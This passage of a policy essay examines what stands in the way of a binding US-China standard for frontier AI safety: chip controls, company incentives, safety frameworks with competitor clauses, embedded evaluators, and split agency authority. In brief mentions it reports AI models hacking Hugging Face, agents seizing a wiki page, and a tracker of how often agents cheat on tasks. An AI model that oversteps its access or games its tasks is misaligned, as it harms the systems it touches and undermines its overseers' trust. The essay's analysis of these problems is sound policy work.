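A Chinese company can also use American chips without importing any. Controls on physical exports didn't stop it from renting computing power in another country, and on November 16, 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to close this gap. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, sets out its main parts:

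- Suppliers need a licence for a data centre anywhere in the world that serves companies based in China or certain other countries, if its chips exceed 12 million units of "aggregate TPP", a measure of computing power. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get one.
- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies based in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports.

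A single H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. That is low enough to cover any data centre that could train a frontier model. The rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media, but it could cover the H200s that Chinese companies had to keep abroad.

Smuggling is harder to measure because successful smugglers leave no record. In the best-known case, US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out chips in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese customers, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The criminal investigation was still open in November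 2026. On December 3, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators he now believed that people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

Megaspeed's business shows why renting and smuggling are difficult to police separately. Inspectors at a Malaysian data centre have to check both that the right number of chips is there and who is using them, because neither check can replace the other. The new rule makes data centres that serve Chinese companies identify their end users. Several bills in the US Senate deal with verifying where the chips are, including one that would have the Commerce Department track them.

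Officials may also choose not to act on what they find. In June 2026, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had held off on blacklisting the AI company DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. At the July hearing, covered in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026), Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the department had added no Chinese company to the list since October, the longest gap in more than a decade. He accused Trump of turning export controls into a "bargaining chip".

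### What the controls do to a common standard

Chip controls could help a safety standard by slowing China down, which gives American developers more time for precautions if they choose to use it, and by giving Washington something to trade. The Biden administration planned to use access to chips as leverage with third countries. Its Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled access to AI chips worldwide, and the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presented it alongside plans to agree security and trust standards with foreign governments. The government never enforced the rule, and the Trump administration formally scrapped it in November 2026.

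A government with no chip industry might well accept a safety standard in return for chips, but China would be harder to persuade. Beijing turned away H200s that Chinese companies wanted, so threatening to withhold them is unlikely to achieve much. The conditions on the H200 licences concern US national security, not whether the buyer tests its models. And if Washington relaxes export controls to keep trade relations calm, it can't offer the same concession again in return for safety commitments.

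The controls may also make China suspicious of American safety proposals. The White House document calls it essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails", and in the next sentence calls for security and trust standards. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the standards were meant to protect the position of American technology. If the government that restricts China's chips also proposes a limit on frontier models, the limit can look like another way to keep China behind, even if the proposal is sincere.

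It is uncertain how far Beijing reasons like this. Despite the controls, it opened a dialogue on AI with Washington in May 2026. On November 18, two days after the remote-access rule, Xi called on Asia-Pacific economies to coordinate more closely on AI, as Stan reports in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (2026). But willingness to coordinate does not mean Beijing would accept a standard written by the United States.

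The effect on chip supply is easier to see. Each interruption, such as the three-month halt in H20 sales, gives Chinese companies another reason to buy Chinese chips, and each Chinese chip they buy weakens American leverage. The United States also loses information. American officials know how many chips Tencent may buy when a seller has to apply for a licence, but they have no such record of chips that Tencent buys from a Chinese supplier. A future agreement limiting training by computing power would be easier to check if both countries used chips from the same few companies.

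Better algorithms will also weaken the controls. Rendall and colleagues expect that developers will eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware, at which point restricting the best chips would no longer prevent it. If the United States wants to offer chips in exchange for a safety standard, its offer is probably worth more now than it will be later.

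## Why AI companies have reasons to resist or loosen a binding standard

Under any standard Washington and Beijing agreed on, AI companies would have to run the tests and hold back the models that failed. Unlike the states in the two-state example, a company also has to consider customers, investors and courts. Some of these give it reasons to resist a binding standard, while others give it reasons to want one.

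### What holding back costs

A better model earns more money. OpenAI tells investors and customers that usage-based pricing lets customers spend more as they find more value, and that more capable models increase what customers can afford to do. A company that withholds a finished model loses the revenue it would have earned, and some customers may move to a rival.

Precautions also cost money before a model is released. In summer 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models and put its largest planned run on hold. Its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays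 to frontier research".

Investors also give AI companies a reason to resist a binding standard, because they value a company largely on how fast they expect it to grow. Anthropic filed in 2026 to sell shares to the public, and a standard that let a regulator delay its models would make it harder for the company to promise growth. Anthropic acknowledges in its main safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

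Companies also have secrets to protect. An inspector may need to see how a developer trains its models, and a rival could use the same details to catch up. Other secrets are merely embarrassing. Fortune (2026) reported evidence in September that OpenAI had kept quiet about an incident in which a group of its AI agents seized control of a page on a German wiki. A standard that required companies to report incidents would remove the option of keeping quiet.

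Finally, much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on outsiders. Suppose releasing a model a month early would earn a developer $300 million but carry a 1% chance of an accident that cost other people $50 billion. The expected harm is $500 million, so society would be better off if the developer waited. But a developer with $20 billion in assets can't pay more than that, so its expected loss is at most $200 million and early release is profitable. If victims could prove who was responsible only half the time, the expected loss would fall to $100 million.

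### Reasons to want a standard

Liability works better for smaller accidents. If the same $500 million of expected harm came from a 25% chance of a $2 billion accident, the developer could afford to pay in full and would do better to wait. For the largest accidents, a government could require insurance, which would make the developer pay for the risk in advance. But an insurer would have to be willing to cover $50 billion, and there is probably too little evidence on AI risks to estimate a 1% chance of an accident.

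Companies also have an incentive to keep customers' trust, particularly when buyers can compare products. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A business that lets agents work on its own systems has good reason to care about these differences.

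The same figures suggest that a standard would restrict some companies far more than others. A 10% limit on cheating would have blocked Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash but none of the other three models. Google would have had one model blocked and one allowed. These are one company's tests, and cheating is only one kind of unsafe behaviour, but they show that a limit on it needn't exclude the most capable models.

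A developer that already takes precautions may also want the law to impose them on its rivals. In 2026, OpenAI called for changes to California's SB 53 that would require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI had already built a system to do this. A legal requirement would make competitors bear a similar cost, so the proposal serves OpenAI's commercial interest as well as safety. This commercial interest is not a reason to reject the proposal, because a standard is easier to enforce when some of the companies it covers want it.

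### Safety policies with a way out

In the meantime, companies write their own standards, which can affect how they develop models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires extra safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level. When OpenAI found in August 2026 that Astra might have reached it, the company tightened security and kept many Astra workloads paused. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns.

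OpenAI controls both its safety framework and the people who apply it. In April 2025, it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On August 18, 2026, eleven days after deciding that Astra might have reached that level, it was still only announcing plans to revise it. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) applied the existing framework. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

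OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also says that if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability but without comparable safeguards, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that its own change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when OpenAI introduced it.

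Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it replaced a policy that committed it to pause if it couldn't make its models acceptably safe, whatever its rivals did. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Semafor reports that one executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

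What remains of the commitment to delay depends on competitors. It applies to "highly capable" models, which can replace Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary.

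Neither condition covers a close race against a rival whose precautions are weak or unknown, which is when a commitment to delay would put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage. A single careless competitor would release Anthropic from the second commitment. Anthropic can still choose to pause, as it clarified in April (Anthropic, 2026), and it promises in its policy to strongly consider doing so. If it justifies a decision largely by arguing that rivals would create the risk anyway, its board and an independent trust must approve that decision.

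In 2025, Google DeepMind similarly wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted comparable ones.

These clauses can let one company's weak safeguards lower the others'. Suppose two developers each block 99% of dangerous requests, and a third releases an equally capable model that blocks 60%. If both careful developers had OpenAI's clause, each could argue that attackers would use the third model anyway, so relaxing its own safeguards would add little risk. Each could then drop to about 61%, but not below the third company's level, so the weakest developer would set the minimum for all of them. If the third company later withdrew its model, attackers would still have two weakly protected ones until their developers noticed and restored the old safeguards.

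A clause can also push a company to strengthen its safeguards. If a competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it. But it doesn't promise to delay a model while it does so.

Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research at the frontier. The argument is serious and follows from the race model. But Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the unconditional commitment before any rival forced it to.

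The change also matters to legislators. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company policies as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Companies have since begun to separate their legal commitments from their voluntary ones. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for legal requirements, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also uses separate documents where the law differs from its policy. This leaves both companies freer to change their voluntary commitments.

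### A Chinese company that held back

Moonshot accepted a worse product without waiting for its rivals when it removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test. It then published the weights on November 4, 2026. Users can strip many safeguards from an open-weight model, but they can't easily restore knowledge the model never learned, so changing the training data is one of the few precautions that may survive release.

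The sacrifice doesn't seem to have hurt Moonshot's position. Sebastian Raschka reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on December 3 the model led the open-weight models on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. It was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, so Moonshot slowed the growth of a dangerous capability but didn't stop it. Moonshot may have wanted to avoid trouble with regulators at home or abroad, but the case still counts against the claim that Chinese developers will never make sacrifices for safety.

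### What outside assessors can see

Companies have recently begun letting outsiders check their work. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised evaluators ongoing access like an employee's and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. On October 15, Anthropic announced that a team from METR, the nonprofit evaluator, had started work (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team has six members, and Anthropic supplies equipment and office space (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

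METR published its first results under this kind of access on November 5. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know how much they are missing but have to trust METR's judgment.

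People disagree about how far to trust METR. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. SE Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

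METR's conduct since then partly answers the first objection. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic declared in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, citing what it expected from future models. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to have published that disagreement. The objection about authority still holds, because METR can't fine Anthropic or stop a release, while a bank regulator can impose penalties.

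OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These arrangements could help with the competitor clauses. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that a rival's safeguards are weaker before it relaxes its own, which is hard to do from outside the rival company. METR now works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. It could in principle judge whether their precautions are comparable without revealing either company's secrets to the other, but only if both allowed it to publish the comparison.

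### Citing China against regulation

American companies often tell politicians that strict rules would help China. In its March 2025 proposals for the White House's AI Action Plan, OpenAI warned of Chinese competition and asked for protection from state AI laws for companies that cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. MIT Technology Review reported in January 2025 that OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying had risen from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, though these totals covered every subject it lobbied on.

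Election spending is much larger. In August 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political network with more than $100 million. Its founders promised to oppose policies they thought would slow innovation or help China gain the lead. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

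The argument about China is reasonable if a rule would delay American companies by longer than their lead. The best Chinese models are some months behind, whereas OpenAI's training pause lasted two weeks. A two-week delay matters more in competition with other American developers, which are closer, but an American law would bind them too. The argument is stronger against a rule that caused long or repeated delays, or that applied to only some American companies.

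### The antitrust obstacle

AI companies that would lose too much ground by slowing down alone could agree to slow down together, but American antitrust law makes such an agreement risky. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and competitors who agree to delay their products can look like a cartel that restricts supply. Customers who win a lawsuit can collect three times their losses.

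Safety motives may not protect AI companies from antitrust liability. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The engineers argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous work, but the Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the problem. AI companies that agreed to delay a model because racing is unsafe would be making a similar argument.

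On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The subscribers will have to show an agreement, since executives can reach the same opinion separately. The law also generally protects companies that ask the government for regulation. But even an unsuccessful lawsuit could make executives more reluctant to discuss restraint.

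Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. Both positions are defensible, because companies can publish test methods and improve their own safeguards without agreeing on what to sell or when, but a joint delay would require such an agreement.

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, consulted antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption for safety talks but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could clarify which information companies may share, with less risk than an exemption that they would use the talks to fix prices or shut out newcomers. But it would protect companies less, because private plaintiffs could still sue.

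Without a binding law, antitrust law makes it easier for companies to weaken safeguards one after another than to strengthen them together. OpenAI can lawfully relax its safeguards by itself after a rival does, but if the two companies agree to hold back their models until both are safer, they risk a lawsuit. A binding law would largely avoid this problem, since companies that separately obey the same rule have made no agreement with each other.

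## How divided government authority blocks enforcement in Washington and Beijing

To enforce a binding law, a government needs an agency that can tell when a model breaks it and act against the developer. Neither the United States nor China has such an agency for frontier models. Asia Society's June 2026 briefing *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this problem the expertise-authority gap. In both countries, the bodies able to evaluate frontier models are separate from those with power over them.

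The briefing splits the government's work on frontier AI into five functions, and different bodies hold them in each country:

| Function | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Technical evaluation | CAISI; the Energy Department for nuclear risks | Research institutes, several of them in the CnAISDA network |
| Security review | National Security Agency (NSA); the cyber agency CISA; National Cyber Director | Cyberspace regulator; ministries of state security and public security; the army |
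| Industrial policy | Commerce Department; White House science office | Industry and science ministries; the planning commission |
| Diplomacy | Treasury, which leads the talks with China; State Department | Foreign ministry |
| Political authorisation | The president and his staff | Xi Jinping and the top party leadership |

### CAISI can test but not stop a release

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, has more experience testing frontier models than any other part of the US government. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let CAISI test their models, and that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. These agreements are voluntary. CAISI can tell a company that its model is dangerous, but it can't fine the company or delay the release.

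CAISI has also had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) reported that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. By November CAISI still had only an acting director, who also runs NIST.

In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations. It still wasn't publishing them in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials said the administration had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House will soften CAISI's findings to please the industry, while others hope being closer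 to the president will bring it more money and attention. It also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order that put other agencies in charge of reviewing frontier models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design a process, and told them only to consult NIST. The process has three main steps:

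- A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides, using a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities.
- If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
- The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The developer can then release the model whatever the government found. The order says it doesn't authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Tanner and colleagues add that the order doesn't explain what the government should do during its 30 days, or whether CAISI's own tests will be used in the review.

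The agencies finished the framework on time in August, but the White House kept it secret. Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. It excludes open-weight models, including many of the best Chinese ones. Officials from several agencies carry out the review, so no single office is in charge of it. A second Axios *Scoop*, from September 2026, reported that companies couldn't scan or photograph the final text and were partly relying on memory. No third party could judge compliance with such a document, so it isn't usable as a technical standard.

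Even a voluntary process can put pressure on companies. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that the order's arrangements could "harden into de facto compliance expectations". Such pressure may have begun before the framework existed. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and OpenAI did so for two weeks.

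The administration added another voluntary measure at the end of September, when the heads of the main AI companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" that describes four layers of safety controls. Trump called it "self-policing and morally binding", according to The American Bazaar's *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026). His administration hasn't said how it will check that the companies comply.

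On October 4, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its members include the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent. The force reports to Trump, so it could settle disputes between agencies. But none of these members comes from the Commerce Department, which houses the government's main AI testers.

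### Stopping a model without a standard

The US government has already shown that it can restrict a model. In mid-June 2026, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to bar foreign nationals, including those working at Anthropic, from using the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Officials feared that foreign adversaries would get around the models' safeguards. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the ban led to a 19-day shutdown that affected all Anthropic's customers.

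The controls rested on rules about military-intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) thought the models' reported offensive abilities gave the department some factual grounds, but found no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreign person worldwide. A customer with employees in Canada sued. On June 30 Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

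The government had not published the criteria for the ban or a procedure for getting it lifted, so other developers couldn't learn from the case which capabilities to avoid or which safeguards to add. The Commerce Department had testers and the legal power to restrict the models, but no public rule connected test results to the use of that power.

The U.S. government is also a customer of AI companies, and on June 5 Trump signed a memorandum that orders agencies to end contracts with those that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. An elected government can reasonably want the final say over how its army uses software, but limits on use are also a common safety measure. If a shared standard banned fully autonomous cyberattacks, for example, a company that enforced the ban against the Pentagon could lose its contracts, unless the standard exempted governments.

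### Federal and state law

The main binding safety rules for American frontier developers come from the states. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation of SB 53, but the state has no testing body like CAISI and no access to the NSA's classified benchmark. California relies mostly on what companies publish and report, so technical expertise and enforcement authority are also divided between Washington and the states.

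The Trump administration wants to replace state AI laws with a single national policy. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. He can't repeal them, so they remain in force unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down. A single federal rule would be simpler for developers and would give American diplomats a definite standard to propose abroad. But if state laws disappeared before a federal one replaced them, the United States would have less binding law to enforce.

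Members of Congress have proposed several bills that would assign authority differently from the executive order, so passing one would take work away from the agencies that have just acquired it. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill to put CAISI into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require independent audits and security tests of frontier systems. The FRONTIER Act would give oversight to civilians, and its co-sponsor Lori Trahan told Nolan (2026) that oversight should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus".

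### Beijing has a regulator but no frontier evaluator

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) runs the security assessments that China requires before release, a power no American agency has. But the CAC's main job is controlling information. Its head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department.

Other Chinese bodies share the remaining authority over AI. The industry ministry sets technical standards, the science ministry funds research, and the National Development and Reform Commission plans investment and data centres. The Ministry of State Security handles intelligence, the Ministry of Public Security handles cybercrime, and the army monitors commercial AI for possible military uses. The foreign ministry represents China abroad but can't give orders to any of them.

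The events China hosted in July 2026 show how many government bodies have a role in AI policy. Tanner and colleagues list five national organisers of the World AI Conference in Shanghai: the foreign, industry, education and science ministries and the planning commission. At the Asia-Pacific meetings the following week, the industry ministry was to host the main ministerial meeting on AI, and the CAC was to host a separate AI forum the next day.

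China's nearest equivalent to CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks launched in February 2025. It has no government powers. It doesn't test models itself, though several members do. One of them, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, published a framework with Concordia AI for managing frontier risks. Asia Society found no sign that these institutes have CAISI's close ties to developers or to the security services. Another member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on a US trade blacklist, which would make it an awkward partner for American testers.

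Asia Society describes the Chinese system as "fragmented by design". Xi spreads responsibility for AI among senior leaders so that no one else controls all of it. But outsiders have to infer much of this from job titles and published documents, which might not reveal a secret testing unit.

The regulator's interests seem to have widened since June. Version 3.0 of the national safety framework and the regulator's autumn warning about loss of control both deal with dangers that have little to do with propaganda. But neither gives China a body that can measure those dangers and block a model because of them.

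### Each agency has its own idea of danger

The agency in charge affects what counts as a safety problem. The NSA breaks into foreign networks and defends American ones, and the order it helps carry out classifies models by their cyber capabilities, so a model that could help a novice make a nerve agent but was poor at hacking wouldn't be a covered frontier model.

In October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions that it developed with CAISI. Many of the questions could serve either a harmless or a harmful purpose. The roughly 30 frontier models Scale tested got about half the answers right, and the best scored about 67%. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could be dangerous. This is worrying, but chemistry scores play no part in the NSA's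 decision about which models to cover.

Authority over AI is also divided in China. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can hold back a chatbot for its answers about Chinese politics, which an American tester wouldn't regard as a safety failure. Officials responsible for industrial growth are likely to see a month's delay mainly as a setback. If each government sent its most powerful AI agency to negotiate, the American agency would want to discuss hacking and the Chinese agency would want to discuss online content.

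Washington and Beijing share some concerns about AI misuse. China's safety framework lists misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as risks, and the US Energy Department has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since April 2024. A standard for preventing AI misuse in such weapons would be easier to agree on than one for AI safety in general, though the CAC and the NSA would both have to let specialists from other agencies write it.

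### Secret thresholds and shared standards

The NSA has good reasons for keeping its cyber threshold secret. A published threshold could reveal which attacks American agencies find hard to stop, or what they can do themselves. The test questions also have to stay private, because otherwise developers could train a model to pass without making it safer.

Developers can't design a model to stay below a secret limit, and a foreign regulator can't apply one. De Mooy suggests publishing part of the rule and keeping the rest secret, as export controls have done for decades. For encryption, the government published the key lengths that required a licence and kept its methods of assessment classified. For AI, it could publish the amount of training computation above which a model needs review and keep the tests secret.

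The EU's AI Act sets its training threshold at 10²⁵ operations and the proposed Great American Artificial Intelligence Act sets its threshold at 10²⁶, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be above the first and below the second. De Mooy also points out that a developer can keep training just under the limit, or make the model more capable after training with methods that need little computation.

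Her proposal would help American companies, which would at least know whether to expect a review, but it would do less for a unified standard. China could adopt the same compute threshold, but if the pass mark stayed secret, Chinese testers might clear a model that the NSA would fail, and neither side could tell which was wrong. A shared standard needs a public pass mark too, even if the questions remain private.

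### Testing a rival's models

A testing body's work for its own government can also weaken its credibility abroad. CAISI's tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3 help Washington understand what a Chinese model can do, but the results also show how America's main competitor is doing and can support an argument for restricting Chinese products. Asia Society therefore considers CAISI awkward as a formal diplomatic counterpart, though indispensable to any serious talks on evaluation. The reported link to the White House makes it even harder for Beijing to treat CAISI as neutral.

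A Chinese tester would face the same suspicion. Chinese researchers argue that they need access to a system to assess it properly, and officials in Washington can easily take that argument as a request for American technology.

Publishing its methods would help CAISI earn trust, at least for open-weight models, but it currently publishes nothing. If it published its full procedure for testing Kimi K3, a laboratory in Shanghai or Singapore could run the same test on the same weights and check the result.

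### Would a decision at the top be enough?

One objection is that this division is a symptom of weak political will. If Trump and Xi really wanted a common standard, they could tell their agencies to cooperate, and the agencies would. Recent American experience supports this. The agencies finished the framework by its 60-day deadline, the Commerce Department imposed and lifted the controls on Anthropic within three weeks, and the Super Intelligence Force appeared days after the September accord. CAISI's small budget and frequent changes of leader were also political choices, as was Xi's division of responsibility.

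The objection is right about much of the authority but weaker on expertise, which takes longer to build. Even AISI, with its much larger budget, needed five months for its Zero Energy test. Fast decisions can also destroy expertise, as when the White House removed Burns. Asia Society accepts that mistrust is fundamental. It argues only that weak institutions explain why political will, when it exists, can fail to produce results, as after the Geneva talks of 2024.

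A leader's decision would probably achieve more in Beijing than in Washington. Xi could have the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) add tests for dangerous capabilities to an approval process that already binds Chinese companies, and the main delay would be finding enough skilled testers. Trump already has a small number of skilled testers, but he would need Congress to create a general licensing system or new fines, because he can't do either by executive order.

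## How laws, standards bodies and international forums have split

A government that could test frontier models and stop dangerous ones would still need a rule to apply, and other governments would have to accept the same rule. Governments have split the work of writing such rules across national laws, standards committees and at least seven international forums. Rivalry explains part of this split, but choosing a common standard is hard even for countries that all want one.

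### Wanting a common rule but not the same one

Suppose the United States and China each have a test for dangerous cyber capabilities. Both would rather share a test than run different ones, because developers would test once and each government could read the other's results. But each prefers its own test, which its companies already know how to run. With made-up numbers, the payoffs might be:

| | China uses the American test | China uses the Chinese test |
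|---|---|---|
| **US uses the American test** | US 3, China 2 | US 1, China 1 |
| **US uses the Chinese test** | US 0, China 0 | US 2, China 3 |

Game theorists call this the battle of the sexes, after a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different shows. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, nobody has to enforce the choice once both sides have made it. If both use the American test, switching back would cut China's payoff from 2 to 1. The hard part is agreeing on a test, because each side can hold out, hoping the other gives way.

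In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), the political scientist Stephen Krasner argued that disputes over global communications were mostly about which point to choose on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where no state can gain unless another loses. The more powerful states usually determined the choice. The United States could photograph other countries from satellites without their consent, and in Krasner's account states never built a common regime for doing so. No country could stop radio interference alone, so states agreed on how to share the spectrum, though the rules shifted with the balance of power.

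Frontier AI has so far looked more like the satellites, because an American or Chinese developer can train a model or publish its weights without any foreign government's consent. Agreement may be easier on AI agents that attack computers in several countries. That problem is closer to radio interference, since no government can deal with it alone.

However, Krasner's argument fits only part of a safety standard. Definitions, report formats and test procedures are largely coordination problems. But if a standard sets a limit that blocks a product, a state may gain by breaking that limit after everyone has agreed to it, as in the two-state example.

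Influence over standards depends on institutions as well as size. Mattli and Büthe (2003), in *Setting International Standards*, argued that firms do better in international bodies when their national system fits the way those bodies work. They later surveyed more than 2,000 firms and conducted over 200 interviews, summarising the results in The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011). ISO and IEC, which together produce about 85% of international product standards, favour firms that hear about a planned standard early and countries that present a single position. A typical European country has one main standards body, which tells firms about planned standards and presents their agreed position internationally. The United States has many competing bodies. European interests therefore tended to win on product standards, while American interests tended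 to win on financial rules, where American institutions fit better.

If this still holds, it should favour Europe and China over the United States in AI standards, since China's system is also centralised. But the surveys are old, and Mattli and Büthe found that governments played little part in the process, which can no longer be assumed. *The Politics of International Standardization*, a newer dissertation, finds that political and strategic motives drive ISO's work, and argues that a country can use standards to gain technological sovereignty. Influence over a standard also matters less if the companies that build most frontier models are free to ignore it.

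### One model in three legal systems

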